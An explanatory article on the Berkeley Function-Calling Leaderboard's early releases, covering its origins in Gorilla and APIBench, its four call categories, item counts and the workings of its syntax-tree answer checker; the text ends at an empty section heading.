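# The Early Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard: Its Categories and Checking Methods

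## Function calling and the leaderboard's first two releases

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a public benchmark for large language models. It measures whether a model can write a correct call to the right function when given a request in ordinary language and descriptions of some software functions. A research group at the University of California, Berkeley, released it in February 2024 and has extended it several times since. In each test during the first seven months, the model received one request and produced one output, which was then judged. In September 2024 the group added multi-turn tests, in which later steps depend on earlier ones.

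### What a function call is

In programming, a function is a named piece of code that takes some inputs, its parameters, and does something with them, such as looking up a price or sending an email. A language model produces only text, so it cannot check today's weather by itself. A developer can, however, tell the model that a weather function exists and let it ask for that function. The description that the developer supplies is the function document. Here is a small one, adapted from an example in G-REPA's *Gorilla*, a copy of the Berkeley project's code repository:

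```json
{
  "name": "get_current_weather",
  "description": "Look up the current weather for a city",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "unit": {"enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"], "type": "string"},
      "location": {"description": "Name of the city", "type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}
```

The document is written in JSON, a common format for structured data. It gives the function's name, its purpose and two parameters. The `location` parameter is required and takes a string, or piece of text. The `unit` parameter is optional and takes one of two fixed values.

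Suppose a user now asks, "What's the weather in San Francisco?" A correct output from the model would be:

```json
{"name": "get_current_weather", "arguments": {"location": "San Francisco"}}
```

That output is the function call, which names a function and gives values for its parameters. In Python, the same call would be `get_current_weather(location="San Francisco")`.

At this point the function has not run. The developer's software has to read the output, recognise a call in it and run the function. Usually the software then passes the result back to the model, which writes the reply that the user sees. *Agentic Design Patterns Part 3, Tool Use* (2024), a newsletter article from deeplearning.ai, describes the model as receiving functions "it can request to call".

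The system that executes a function call can be separate from the model that requests it. *Teaching Large Language Models to Use Tools at Scale* (Patil, 2024), the doctoral dissertation of the leaderboard's lead author, describes GoEx, a program built to execute calls that a model has written. GoEx keeps the user's credentials away from the model, prompts the user for permissions and offers ways to undo an action. Because of this separation, a benchmark tester can examine a call as text without running it, or run it and look at the result. The early leaderboard used both methods, on different items.

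### Native and prompted mode

A developer can get a function call from a model in two ways. In native mode, the developer passes the function documents through a dedicated part of the provider's interface, and the provider returns the call in a structured form, separate from prose. In prompted mode, the developer puts the function documents in a text prompt with instructions on how to write a call, then extracts the call from the model's reply.

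Native mode differs less from prompting than it seems to. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, explains that training data for function calling contains a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) listing the available tools. So a model in native mode also reads text about its tools, but that text follows a layout the model saw thousands of times in training, whereas a home-made prompt may not.

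A leaderboard that compares many vendors needs both modes, partly because some models have no native mode. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of Polish language models, gives results for version 2.3 in prompted mode and version 2.5 in native mode. A leaderboard that tested only native mode would have had to leave out version 2.3.

The other reason is that the choice of mode can raise or lower a score considerably. In a setting with few tools on *MCPVerse* (2025), a different benchmark of tool use, Claude-4-Sonnet scored 62.28 in native mode and 35.55 in prompted mode, while Qwen3-235B scored 44.82 native and 49.66 prompted. The explanation offered for Claude's lower prompted score is a mismatch between the layout of the test prompt and the layout in the model's training. With more tools, Qwen also did better in native mode (53.18, against 37.99 prompted), so the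 better mode can change even for a single model.

Results on later versions of BFCL are just as mixed. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), two small Llama models did better in prompted mode across all categories, although their developer had trained them for native calls. GPT-5 nano did better prompted on simple tasks and better native on multi-turn ones. The raw outputs suggested that the gap on simple tasks arose because the model answered easy arithmetic questions without calling the provided function, which BFCL treats as a failure.

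These results all date from 2025 and 2026, so they show how large the effect of mode can be, not how large it was on the 2024 leaderboard. But mode already mattered in 2024. *Hammer* (2024), a paper on function-calling models for phones and other devices, reproduces part of the leaderboard as it stood on 20 September 2024, the day before the multi-turn release. Each row ranks a model in a particular mode rather than the model alone, with "FC" for native and "Prompt" for prompted. Versions of GPT-4 in prompted mode held the first five places, with overall scores from 85.79 down to 83.35, even though OpenAI offered native function calling for these models.

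### Gorilla and APIBench

The leaderboard grew out of Gorilla, a Berkeley project whose first paper appeared in May 2023. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions that one piece of software offers to other programs. The Gorilla paper also uses the word for a single call to one of these functions. In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) further trained LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, to write API calls. They then needed a test to compare the resulting model with GPT-4.

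Their test, APIBench, drew on 1,645 entries from three public catalogues of machine-learning models: 925 from HuggingFace, 626 from TensorFlow Hub and 94 from Torch Hub. GPT-4 wrote ten requests that each entry would satisfy, under instructions not to name the API or hint at it. For example, a model under test might be asked for help identifying the objects in a picture, and it would have to write the line of code that loads a suitable image model.

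Such answers are hard to grade. Programmers normally check code with unit tests, which run it on known inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. But the catalogues held more than 40 models that could classify an image, and one family, DenseNet, came in four configurations. A unit test has trouble telling whether an answer loads the right one. Running every answer was also impractical for a university group, since each might need its own libraries, driver versions and an expensive graphics processor.

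So the group compared the structure of the calls instead. A parser turns a line of code into an abstract syntax tree (AST), a branching diagram that has the function's name at the top and its arguments below, and omits spacing and layout. The grading program built this tree for the model's call and searched a database of known calls for one that contained the same branches. For a call to `torch.hub.load` with the repository `pytorch/vision`, the model name `densenet121` and the setting `pretrained=True`, the program looked for an entry that matched the function, the repository and the model name. It ignored `pretrained=True` because Python lets a caller leave that argument out.

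Each call was scored as correct, a hallucination or an error. A call that matched no entry counted as a hallucination, because the model had invented a tool. A call that picked or used a real API wrongly counted as an error. On Torch Hub requests, with no documentation in the prompt, GPT-4 got 38.70% right, hallucinated 36.55% and made errors on 24.7%. Gorilla got 59.13% right, hallucinated 6.98% and made errors on 33.87%. Gorilla's lead came entirely from inventing fewer tools, since it made more errors than GPT-4 did.

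In the 2024 NeurIPS version of the paper, Patil, Zhang and colleagues tested the matching program by checking 100 random Gorilla outputs by hand. The program and the human check agreed on every output, passing the same 78 and rejecting the rest. When the group tried to run the code, 72 worked. They attributed the difference of six to faults outside the API call itself, such as a supporting line that tried to loop over a single number. This is good evidence that the program could identify the right API. But the sample was small and came from one model, which the group had trained on calls in exactly this form, so it doesn't show how well the program handled more unusual outputs from other models.

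The method could recognise only the APIs in its database, so a real API missing from the database would look invented, and a larger sample would not have fixed this. The problem was serious for HuggingFace, which hosted about 203,000 models at the time, because APIBench contained only 925 of them. On HuggingFace questions, the group used full matching only for Gorilla. For every other model, it checked only whether the answer named the right domain, meaning the right kind of task. Gorilla's HuggingFace score and the other models' scores are therefore based on different criteria.

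Every request in APIBench also required exactly one call, so the benchmark could not test whether a model would refrain from making a call when none was needed. It required little work with arguments. For Torch Hub, according to Patil's dissertation, the program checked the repository and the model name, which are two parts of a catalogue reference. This did not test whether a model could take "San Francisco" from a user's sentence and put it in the right parameter of a weather function.

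### From APIBench to a general test

In November 2023 the group released the project's next model, OpenFunctions, which moved towards that kind of task. Unlike Gorilla's prompt, its prompt contains several function documents, and the model has to return the right function with the arguments filled in. This is function calling as most developers now know it. It can't be graded against a catalogue of known calls, because developers can describe any function they like.

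For the second version of OpenFunctions, the group collected 65,283 examples from Python packages, Java and JavaScript code, public web APIs and command-line tools. To vary the examples, they renamed functions so that the model could not memorise which name goes with which request, added functions that the request did not need, rewrote requests to need several calls, and included cases where no supplied function would help. The leaderboard's test categories follow the same patterns.

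In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why function calling had no standard benchmark. One is that it is hard to decide when a call is valid. In the weather example, the model might write "San Francisco, CA" instead of "San Francisco", or add `unit="fahrenheit"` when the user never mentioned units. A strict comparison with one stored answer would fail these calls even if they served the user well, while a loose comparison might pass calls that wouldn't. The group's main response was again to compare syntax trees, which avoids running every function and so can cover thousands of them.

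Their other reason is that functions that are both diverse and real are hard to obtain. APIBench had drawn only on machine learning, where three websites had already collected the functions. Large collections from elsewhere did exist. ToolBench, a dataset from about the same time, spans more than 16,000 real-world APIs, according to RLHF Book. So the claim that there was no standard benchmark is best read as meaning that none combined broad material with a trusted way to mark the answers. The claim is also the authors' account of their own motive, written more than a year after the first release, when the leaderboard was already a success.

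### The releases

The project's list of updates, as copied by G-REPA, gives the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2023 | APIBench and its grading code |
| 16 November 2023 | OpenFunctions, first version |
| 25 February 2024 | OpenFunctions, second version |
| 26 February 2024 | Leaderboard, first release |
| 20 August 2024 | Leaderboard, second release |
| 21 September 2024 | Leaderboard, third release (multi-turn) |

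The first release used requests and functions that its authors had curated. *Granite Code Models* (2024), an early outside paper that used the benchmark, describes it as 1,700 functions in four categories, which differ in how many functions the model can choose from and how many calls it must write. The second release added material from users and was the newest version for only a month, compared with nearly six for the first.

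The second version of OpenFunctions came out one day before the leaderboard. The group was therefore ranking its own model, which was trained on the same kinds of task as the test. In *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard*, a short note of 13 March, Willison (2024) observed that the Berkeley model was the only non-proprietary one in the top ten. In the rows that *Hammer* reproduces from 20 September, Gorilla-OpenFunctions-v2 had fallen to nineteenth place with a score of 79.10, behind several other open models, though by then the leaderboard's second release had also changed the components of the overall score.

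## The four call categories

The first release of the leaderboard sorted its function-calling items into four categories: simple, multiple, parallel and parallel-multiple. These names are easy to misread, so it is safer to start from a definition that does not rely on them. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) provide one in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*. They study models that run the same layers several times before writing each piece of text. To find out which kinds of function calling benefit from the extra computation, they had to define exactly how the kinds differ.

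A task can be described by the number of functions in the prompt, the number of calls in the correct answer, and the dependencies between those calls. A call depends on another if it needs the other's result as an input. In symbols, the functions in the prompt form a set T, and the correct answer is a graph (C, E), where C contains the calls and E contains an arrow from call A to call B if B depends on A.

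NESTful, a benchmark built around dependencies, illustrates such an arrow. One request is for the average of the numbers between 6 and 34 that are divisible by 5. In the stored solution, `add(6, 4)` gives 10, the smallest such number, and `subtract(34, 4)` gives 30, the largest. A third call adds 10 and 30, and a fourth divides the sum by 2 to get 20. The third call needs the results of the first two, and the fourth needs the result of the third, so E contains three arrows.

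In the leaderboard's four categories E is always empty. A program could run all the calls in an answer at the same time.

| Category | Functions in the prompt | Calls in the correct answer | Dependencies | Skill the category adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | one | one | none | filling in the arguments |
| Multiple | two to four | one | none | choosing a function |
| Parallel | one | two or more | none | working out how many calls to make |
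| Parallel-multiple | two or more | two or more | none | choosing functions and working out the calls |

In their formal comparison, Popescu and colleagues allow "one or more" functions in the parallel category, but elsewhere they describe the task as repeated calls to a single function, and their example has only one. The table above uses the narrower description. With one function in the prompt, the model doesn't have to choose between functions, so the category tests only whether it makes the right calls to that function.

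### One call: simple and multiple

Popescu and colleagues also print a shortened item for each category, taken from the leaderboard's executable sets. These sets mirror the four categories but use functions that a program can run.

The simple item describes a biased die that lands on six with probability 0.6, and asks how likely exactly five sixes are in 20 rolls. The prompt contains one function, and the correct answer is:

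```python
calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)
```

Here `n` is the number of rolls, `k` the number of sixes and `p` the chance of a six on each roll. The model only has to match three numbers in the request to these parameters, because the function would do the calculation. A model might swap `n` and `k`, or set `p` to 1/6 because the request mentions a die, instead of using the probability in the request. With one function and one call, there are few other ways to fail besides writing a malformed call or none at all.

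The multiple item asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls of a fair die. This time the prompt also contains a second function, `get_weather_data(coordinates)`. The correct answer is:

```python
calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=1/6)
```

The multiple category adds a choice between functions and is meant to expose calls to the wrong one. That error seems very unlikely in this item, since weather data is no help with dice. The value of `p` is probably harder to get right, because the request doesn't include it and the model has to know how a fair die behaves. A model can therefore fail a multiple item by choosing the right function but giving it a wrong argument.

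In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) call a function a "distractor" if it is in the prompt but wrong for the request. They argue that in real use the wrong functions are often related to what the user wants, and they built their training data to reflect this. For each request, they retrieved the 20 most similar functions and had a language model remove any that could have answered it. They kept the closest of the rest, which are far harder distractors than a weather function next to a question about dice.

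The scores also suggest that choosing a function was not the main obstacle. In tests by Popescu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, got 95.5% of the simple items and 96.0% of the multiple items right. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Greenstein and colleagues trained on their own data got 82.0% and 91.0%.

The multiple items have their own requests and functions; they are not the simple items with distractors added. Their arguments may well be easier to fill in, which could explain why a model would score higher on them despite having more functions to choose from. So the gap between a model's simple and multiple scores doesn't measure its skill at choosing functions.

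### What "multiple" does not mean

Popescu and colleagues point out that "multiple" refers to the number of candidate functions, not the number of calls. Each item in the multiple category has only one call. The category list in the project's own code repository wrongly describes the category as several function calls in sequence, as does NVIDIA's documentation.

Someone who believes that description will take a high multiple score as evidence that a model can carry a task through several steps. Qwen3-8B scored 96.0% on multiple, but it reached the correct final result only 34.5% of the time on NESTful, where later calls use the results of earlier ones. The two benchmarks use different functions and requests, so the size of the gap means little in itself. Still, anyone who chose Qwen3-8B for chained tasks because of its multiple score would be disappointed.

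The correct definition of "multiple" also explains some patterns of scores. The small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 33.8% on simple items, 37.0% on multiple items and zero on both parallel and parallel-multiple items, so it scored only where one call was enough. If "multiple" meant calls in sequence, these results would make little sense, because the model could sometimes complete a chain of calls but could never write two unrelated ones.

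A developer who trusted the description might also waste effort by responding to a low score in the multiple category with training examples that chain calls together, when the model needed practice at telling functions apart.

### Several calls: parallel and parallel-multiple

The parallel item asks Spotify to play Taylor Swift for 20 minutes and Maroon 5 for 15. The prompt contains one function, and the correct answer calls it twice:

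```python
spotify.play(artist="Taylor Swift", duration=20)
spotify.play(artist="Maroon 5", duration=15)
```

Neither call needs the other's result, and the grading program accepts them in either order. The prompt doesn't specify that there should be two calls, so the model has to infer this from an ordinary sentence. This can lead to new errors, such as stopping after Taylor Swift, putting both artists into a single call, or giving each artist the other's duration.

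A "parallel" item can also involve just one tool. In this item the model calls the same tool twice, although Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, describe the category as one where the model must call "more than one tool".

The parallel-multiple item asks for the current weather in Ottawa and also for the probability of 5 wins in ten independent attempts, each with an even chance of success. The correct answer is:

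```python
get_weather_data(coordinates=[45.4215, -75.6972])
calc_binomial_probability(n=10, k=5, p=0.5)
```

The model has to split the request, match each part to a function and fill in the arguments for both calls. It can make any error from the other three categories, and it can also answer one part of the request correctly but leave out the other.

This item also requires outside knowledge, because the user names a city and the function takes coordinates. Ordinary software might look up the coordinates with one call and pass them to the weather function in the next. None of the four categories includes this kind of dependency between calls, so the model has to supply the coordinates from memory.

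Popescu and colleagues' scores, in per cent, show how much the number of calls can affect performance. In the table, "released" means the developer's published instruction-following version. "Fine-tuned" means a base model that the researchers trained further on Hermes, a public set of function-calling examples.

| Model | Simple | Multiple | Parallel | Parallel-multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, released | 95.5 | 96.0 | 91.5 | 89.5 |
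| Qwen3-4B, released | 93.0 | 92.5 | 87.5 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 94.3 | 87.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, released | 33.8 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 88.2 | 86.0 | 69.0 | 60.5 |

The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B did slightly better than the released version on simple items but failed almost every item that needed more than one call. Size can't explain this, since both versions have 4 billion parameters. The training data alone can't explain it either, since Llama-3.2-3B reached 69.0% on parallel items after training on the same examples. The model may have learned to stop after one call, or it may have written several calls in a form that the grading program could not read. The scores don't show which, but they do show that a model can score very well on simple and multiple items and still fail almost every request like the Spotify one.

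Weak models can get better at choosing functions and at making several calls without getting much better at items that need both. Popescu and colleagues compared ordinary and looped versions of two small models, with each model's two versions fine-tuned the same way. Looping raised Llama-3.2-1B's multiple score from 28.5% to 40.5% and its parallel score from 14.0% to 31.0%, but its parallel-multiple score only from 5.0% to 6.0%. OLMo-2-1B gained 8 points on multiple items and 12 on parallel items, but only 2 on parallel-multiple items. The difference mostly disappears in strong models. The released Qwen3-4B, for example, did slightly better on parallel-multiple items than on parallel ones.

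### How parallel-multiple answers fail

Greenstein and colleagues trained three copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on equally large sets of about 1,800 examples. One set was their own synthetic data, and the other two were samples from the published datasets APIGen and ToolACE. They then sorted the models' failures on the 200 parallel-multiple items by type. The percentages below are shares of all 200 items.

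| Training data | Correct | Unparseable output | Wrong number of calls | Right number, wrong name or value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 80% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| APIGen | 83.5% | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| ToolACE | 55% | 2% | 36% | 7% |

Only six of the 600 answers failed because they were unparseable, meaning the grading program could not read them as a list of calls. Models that made the wrong number of calls usually made too few. In failed answers with the right number of calls, the mistake was usually in a parameter's value rather than in the function's name.

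Among answers with the right number of calls, about 11% from each of the three models had errors in names or values (20 of 180 for their own data, 20 of 187 for APIGen and 14 of 124 for ToolACE). The ToolACE model made such errors on only 7% of all items because so many of its answers had already failed on the number of calls. Nearly all of the difference between ToolACE's 55% and APIGen's 83.5% therefore comes from making too few or too many calls.

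The ToolACE model could write several calls to one function. It scored 77.5% on parallel items, only 4.5 points below the model trained on the researchers' own data. It struggled mainly when the calls had to go to different functions, which suggests that it often handled one part of a request and dropped another. This weakness doesn't show in the average over all the Python items, where the ToolACE model scored 77.8%, just ahead of the APIGen model's 77.1%.

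Sassella and colleagues call parallel-multiple the most complex category, which is true of its structure, but it isn't always the hardest in practice. The APIGen model scored 83.5% on it, 72.5% on parallel items and 61.5% on simple Python items. All three models failed a larger share of the simple items than of the parallel-multiple items where they had made the right number of calls, even though every call in an answer has to be right for the item to count. This may be partly because a model gets the number of calls right on easier items, but the arguments in the parallel-multiple items were probably also easier to fill in. The category's particular difficulty was in finding every call that the request needed, and how difficult that was depended heavily on what the model had been trained on.

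These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model in 2026, so the percentages don't describe the commercial models that led the leaderboard in 2024. The three copies differed mainly in their training data, but they also differed in learning rate. The APIGen model did very badly with the settings used for the other two, so the researchers trained it with a lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the model smaller. Its low rate of missing calls therefore shouldn't be credited to the APIGen data alone.

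### The number of items

Greenstein and colleagues used the curated Python items from the first release. They count 1,240 items, including the 200 parallel-multiple items and 240 irrelevance items, where the model should make no call. That leaves 800 for the other three categories.

The scores that Popescu and colleagues report imply that there were 400 simple items and 200 in each of the other three categories. Every multiple and parallel score is a whole or half per cent, as 200 items would produce. Their overall scores also match a weighting of 40% for simple items and 20% for each other category. For Qwen3-8B, that gives 0.4 × 95.5 + 0.2 × (96.0 + 91.5 + 89.5) = 93.6, the overall score they report. The average scores that Greenstein and colleagues report are consistent with the same counts.

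Sassella and colleagues count 1,150 curated items in Python, Java and JavaScript, and put the irrelevance items in a separate group. Subtracting the 1,000 Python items that need a call leaves 150 in Java and JavaScript.

| Curated items | Number |
|---|---|
| Simple, Python | 400 |
| Multiple, Python | 200 |
| Parallel, Python | 200 |
| Parallel-multiple, Python | 200 |
| Irrelevance, Python | 240 |
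| Java and JavaScript | 150 |
| Total | 1,390 |

*Granite Code Models* counts 1,700 functions, but these are more likely to be items, since each item in the multiple category contains two to four functions. If so, about 310 items are missing from the table. The most likely candidates are the executable sets, which the leaderboard scored by running the calls. All of this assumes that the curated sets stayed the same size between the first release and the later copies that these researchers used.

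In a category with 200 items, each item is worth half a percentage point. If a model gets 85% right, the margin of sampling error is about 5 points either way, so a lead of 2 or 3 points in one category is weak evidence that one model is better than another. The simple category has 400 items, which reduces the margin to about 3.5 points.

Similar items can make a benchmark less informative than its size suggests. Greenstein and colleagues measured the distance in meaning between each request in the 1,240 Python items and its nearest neighbour. The average was 0.29, against 0.50 for a sample of the same size from their own data. They had designed their data to score well on this measure, so the comparison favours their data. The leaderboard's requests were also less varied on four measures that they had not used in the design, but by much smaller margins. The printed examples show the repetition,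 as three of the four use the same binomial function.

### Java, JavaScript, REST and SQL

The Java and JavaScript items belong to the simple category, where each item has one function and one call. They test whether a model can fill in arguments correctly in a language other than Python. For example, Java and JavaScript use `true`, `false` and `null` where Python uses `True`, `False` and `None`. A model trained mostly on Python might understand the request and pick the right function but still write a value that is invalid in Java or JavaScript.

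Java's type system is stricter than Python's. Python has one integer type, while Java has several, including `int` and the larger `long`. Java also distinguishes a fixed-length array from an `ArrayList`, which can grow. A Java function document specifies a type for each parameter, and the model has to write a value that fits it. JavaScript's types are less strict, but it has its own notation for objects, and its functions often take other functions as arguments.

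The Java and JavaScript items are all simple ones, so the leaderboard had no curated test of choosing between functions or making several calls in either language. These items can also make published scores harder to compare. The simple scores that Popescu and colleagues report are consistent with a set of 400 Python items, whereas a simple score that included Java and JavaScript would cover 550 items.

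REST and SQL items take different kinds of arguments from items in general programming languages. REST is a common convention for web services: a program sends a request to a web address and receives data back. The function in a REST item sends such a request, and the model must supply the address and the details of the query. A misspelt field name can make the service return an error. The leaderboard marked REST items by running the calls, so they tested a model against services outside the benchmark.

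SQL is the standard language for querying databases. In an SQL item, the function's parameters hold the parts of a query, such as the table, the columns and the conditions a row must meet. Filling them in is closer to writing code than to copying a city's name out of a sentence, because a condition like "customers who joined after 2020" has to become an expression the database can evaluate. Sassella and colleagues list only Python, Java and JavaScript for the curated group in the leaderboard's third version, so scores for that group don't cover REST or SQL.

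## Checking a call by its structure

The leaderboard judged most of its items without running the model's call. It parsed the call into an abstract syntax tree and compared the tree with the one answer stored for that item, checking every argument. APIBench's program had instead searched a whole database for a call with the same branches.

The checker's code is public. Llama Stack's *feat*, a change to Meta's toolkit for building applications on language models, adds a port of the code made after the leaderboard's third release. The part that handles single-turn items is probably older, because Llama Stack's *factor in diff review comments*, an earlier revision of the port, deletes a list of model names in which the latest date is 6 August 2024, two weeks before the second release. Some details may still differ from the February 2024 code.

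### A worked example

The following item is a constructed example, not one from the leaderboard. The prompt contains one function document:

```json
{
  "name": "get_forecast",
  "description": "Get the weather forecast for a city",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "dict",
    "properties": {
      "city": {"type": "string"},
      "days": {"type": "integer"},
      "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
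    },
    "required": ["city", "days"]
  }
}
```

The user asks, "What will the weather be like in New York for the next three days?" The stored answer is:

```json
{"get_forecast": {
  "city": ["New York", "New York City"],
  "days": [3],
  "unit": ["fahrenheit", ""]
}}
```

Each parameter has a list of accepted values, and the model may use any one of them. The empty string in the list for `unit` means the model may leave `unit` out.

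| Model's output | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `get_forecast(city="New York", days=3)` | pass | both values are on their lists, and `unit` is optional |
| `get_forecast(city="new york", days=3)` | pass | the comparison ignores capital letters |
| `get_forecast(city="New York", days="3")` | fail | `"3"` is text, and the document asks for an integer |
| `get_forecast(city="NYC", days=3)` | fail | "NYC" is not an accepted value |
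| `get_forecast(city="New York", days=3, hourly=True)` | fail | the function has no parameter called `hourly` |

The "NYC" verdict is the hardest to defend, because most weather services would accept the name. The checker only compares values against a list, so it marks "NYC" wrong just as it would "Boston". Listing several accepted values makes the comparison less strict, but a wording still passes only if the person who wrote the answer included it. This also applies to "San Francisco, CA", the earlier example of why a single stored answer would be too strict.

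A call with `unit="celsius"` would fail too. The function allows Celsius and the user never mentioned a unit, but the stored answer requires the call to either use Fahrenheit or omit the unit. The person writing the stored answer has to decide which units would suit someone asking about New York.

### Reading the output

The checker begins by turning the model's text into a tree. It deletes line breaks, adds square brackets around the text if they are missing, and passes the result to Python's own parser. It then reduces each call in the tree to a name and a set of arguments:

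```python
[{"get_forecast": {"city": "New York", "days": 3}}]
```

In native mode the tester only has to rearrange the provider's output into this form. In prompted mode the model has to write something the parser can read. A correct call with "Here is the function call:" in front of it fails, because that sentence isn't Python. (For items where no call is right, the same failure to parse counts in the model's favour.)

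Deleting line breaks can make the parser reject an answer that contains several calls. Suppose a model writes the two Spotify calls from the parallel example on separate lines, with no comma between them. Once the line break is deleted, the closing bracket of the first call runs into the name of the second, and the parser rejects the whole answer. The model has to write the calls as a list, separated by commas. This is one way a model could do well on single calls and score almost nothing on parallel items, as the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B did, although its scores do not show that this was the cause.

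The decoder also treats arguments differently from Python. It collects named arguments, such as `city="New York"`, and ignores unnamed ones. So `get_forecast("New York", 3)`, which would work in Python, reaches the next step with no arguments and fails. But the decoder unpacks a dictionary, a set of named values in curly brackets, so `get_forecast({"city": "New York", "days": 3})` passes. Python would reject that call because it supplies one argument where the function requires two. The exception is presumably for models that write their arguments in the style of JSON.

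The decoder evaluates simple arithmetic, so `p=1/6` in the fair-die example becomes 0.1666…. It reads a bare word as text, so a model that writes `true`, as in JSON, instead of Python's `True` supplies the text "true" and fails if the parameter takes a Boolean (true or false) value.

Notation can account for a large share of a model's errors. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 309 items from the leaderboard's fourth version. Each model answered once with JSON calls through the provider's interface and once with a short Python script. GPT-4o got 81.9% right with JSON and 55.0% with scripts, and GPT-4.1 fell from 81.9% to 62.1%. Both models tended to write a literal `\n` where a longer script needed a line break, so the script crashed and the item scored zero. Patel and colleagues used their own scoring program, and the early leaderboard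 did not ask for scripts. But if a checker has to parse an output before comparing it, its score combines the ability to choose the right call with the ability to write it in the right notation.

### The function and its parameters

Once it has a list of calls, the checker counts them. Items in the simple and multiple categories need exactly one call, so a model fails if it makes the right call and then adds another.

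Next, the checker compares the function's name with the name in the stored answer, which it must match exactly, including capitalization. OpenAI's interface allows only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens in function names, so it doesn't accept a name with a dot, such as `spotify.play`. For 39 models and model variants, the code that Llama Stack deleted changed the dot in the expected name to an underscore. Without that step, an OpenAI model in native mode would have failed every item whose function had a dotted name, even if the call was otherwise correct.

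The checker then checks that every required parameter is present. Next, it rejects any parameter in the model's call that the function document doesn't contain, like `hourly` in the example. It also rejects any that the stored answer doesn't contain. If the author of the New York answer had forgotten `unit`, a call with `unit="fahrenheit"` would fail, even though the document offers it. So the stored answer needs an entry for every optional parameter that a model might reasonably fill in.

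The checker stops at the first fault and gives no partial credit, so a call with one wrong value scores the same as a call to the wrong function or no call at all. Error counts based on the checker's messages therefore include only the first fault found in each call. For example, a call with a missing parameter and a wrong value is counted only under the missing parameter.

All-or-nothing scoring may explain some large swings in scores. In *Notation Matters*, Kutschka and Geiger (2026) rewrote the function documents in a compact notation called TOON, while the models still wrote their calls in JSON. On the leaderboard's curated items, Mistral-Small-24B fell from 89% to 53%. Kutschka and Geiger suggest that small models with little experience of TOON are especially vulnerable under strict comparison. The same change raised the model's score on another tool-use benchmark by 13 points, so it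 could evidently read TOON well enough for some purposes.

### Types

Each parameter in the function document has a type, and the model's value must be of that type. The checker is strict about this for Python items. It does not accept the text `"3"` or the value `True` as an integer, even though Python treats `True` as 1 in a sum.

The checker makes an exception for whole numbers where the document specifies a decimal, because Python converts them automatically. It rejects decimals where the document specifies a whole number, so `days=3.0` fails. It also accepts a list where the document specifies a tuple, Python's fixed sequence, because the stored answers are in JSON, which represents tuples as lists. According to a comment in the code, this lets some wrong calls through.

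For a list, the checker also looks at the type of each element. If the elements are themselves lists, it doesn't check the types inside them.

The checker has a separate rule for variables. If a user asks a model to sort the list held in a variable called `scores`, the correct argument is the name `scores`, not an actual list. The decoder turns the name into text, and the stored answer also contains text, but the function document specifies a list. When the stored value's type differs from the documented type in this way, the checker treats the value as a variable and accepts only text that matches the name exactly, including capitals.

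### Values

A number or Boolean must equal one of the accepted values, with no tolerance for rounding. In the fair-die item, `p=1/6` would match a stored 1/6, but `p=0.167` would fail unless the author had listed it too. The coordinates of Ottawa raise the same problem, since a model could reasonably round them to two decimal places or four. Running the call and comparing results can give a different verdict in such cases.

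The checker compares text less strictly. In both the model's text and the accepted values, it first changes all letters to lower case, deletes spaces, commas, full stops, slashes, hyphens, underscores, asterisks and carets (`^`), and turns single quotation marks into double ones. According to a comment in the code, this avoids penalizing a model for writing "April 1,2024" instead of "April 1, 2024". In the worked example, "New York", "new-york" and "NEWYORK" all become `newyork` and pass.

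Deleting punctuation can also make different values look the same. The dates 1/11/2024 and 11/1/2024 both become `1112024`, so a model that swapped the month and day would pass. The formulas `x^2`, `x*2`, `x/2` and `x-2` all become `x2`. This matters only for parameters that take a date or a formula as text, and only when a model makes one of these mistakes.

For a list, the checker normalises any text elements and then requires the same elements in the same order. For a dictionary, it checks the value of each key against that key's list of accepted values in the stored answer. A list of dictionaries must have the right number of dictionaries in the right order.

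If a dictionary contains another dictionary, the checker only tests whether the inner one is equal to the expected one. Differences in capital letters and punctuation therefore matter, and the checker allows no alternatives for the inner keys. According to a comment in the code, the leaderboard's data contained only simple dictionaries, so a more detailed check wasn't needed.

Finally, the checker looks for parameters that the model left out. Each of these must have the empty string among its accepted values, which marks it as optional. As a side effect, a model can also supply the empty string explicitly, so `unit=""` passes when `unit` is optional. `unit="-"` passes too, because normalisation deletes the hyphen.

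### Java and JavaScript

Java and JavaScript items go through a different parser, which returns each argument as text. A converter then turns the text into the nearest Python value, based on the type in the function document. Java's `byte`, `short`, `integer` and `long` all become Python integers, `float` and `double` become floats, and a `HashMap` becomes a dictionary. An `ArrayList`, a `Queue` and a `Stack` all become lists. JavaScript has a similar but shorter conversion table, in which a `Bigint` becomes an ordinary integer. The checker then compares the values as it does for Python.

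After conversion, an ordinary integer is indistinguishable from a `long`, and a stack from a queue, so the converter has to catch any mistake that depends on Java's finer distinctions.

The checker also expects arguments written as `name=value`, as in Python, although neither Java nor JavaScript has named arguments. A Java programmer would write only the values, in the order the function defines, and the checker would fail that call. These items test whether a model can write Java or JavaScript values inside a call that follows the leaderboard's own convention.

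The Llama Stack port imports both converters from a package that is not part of the change. If that package is missing, every Java and JavaScript answer counts as wrong.

### Several calls in any order

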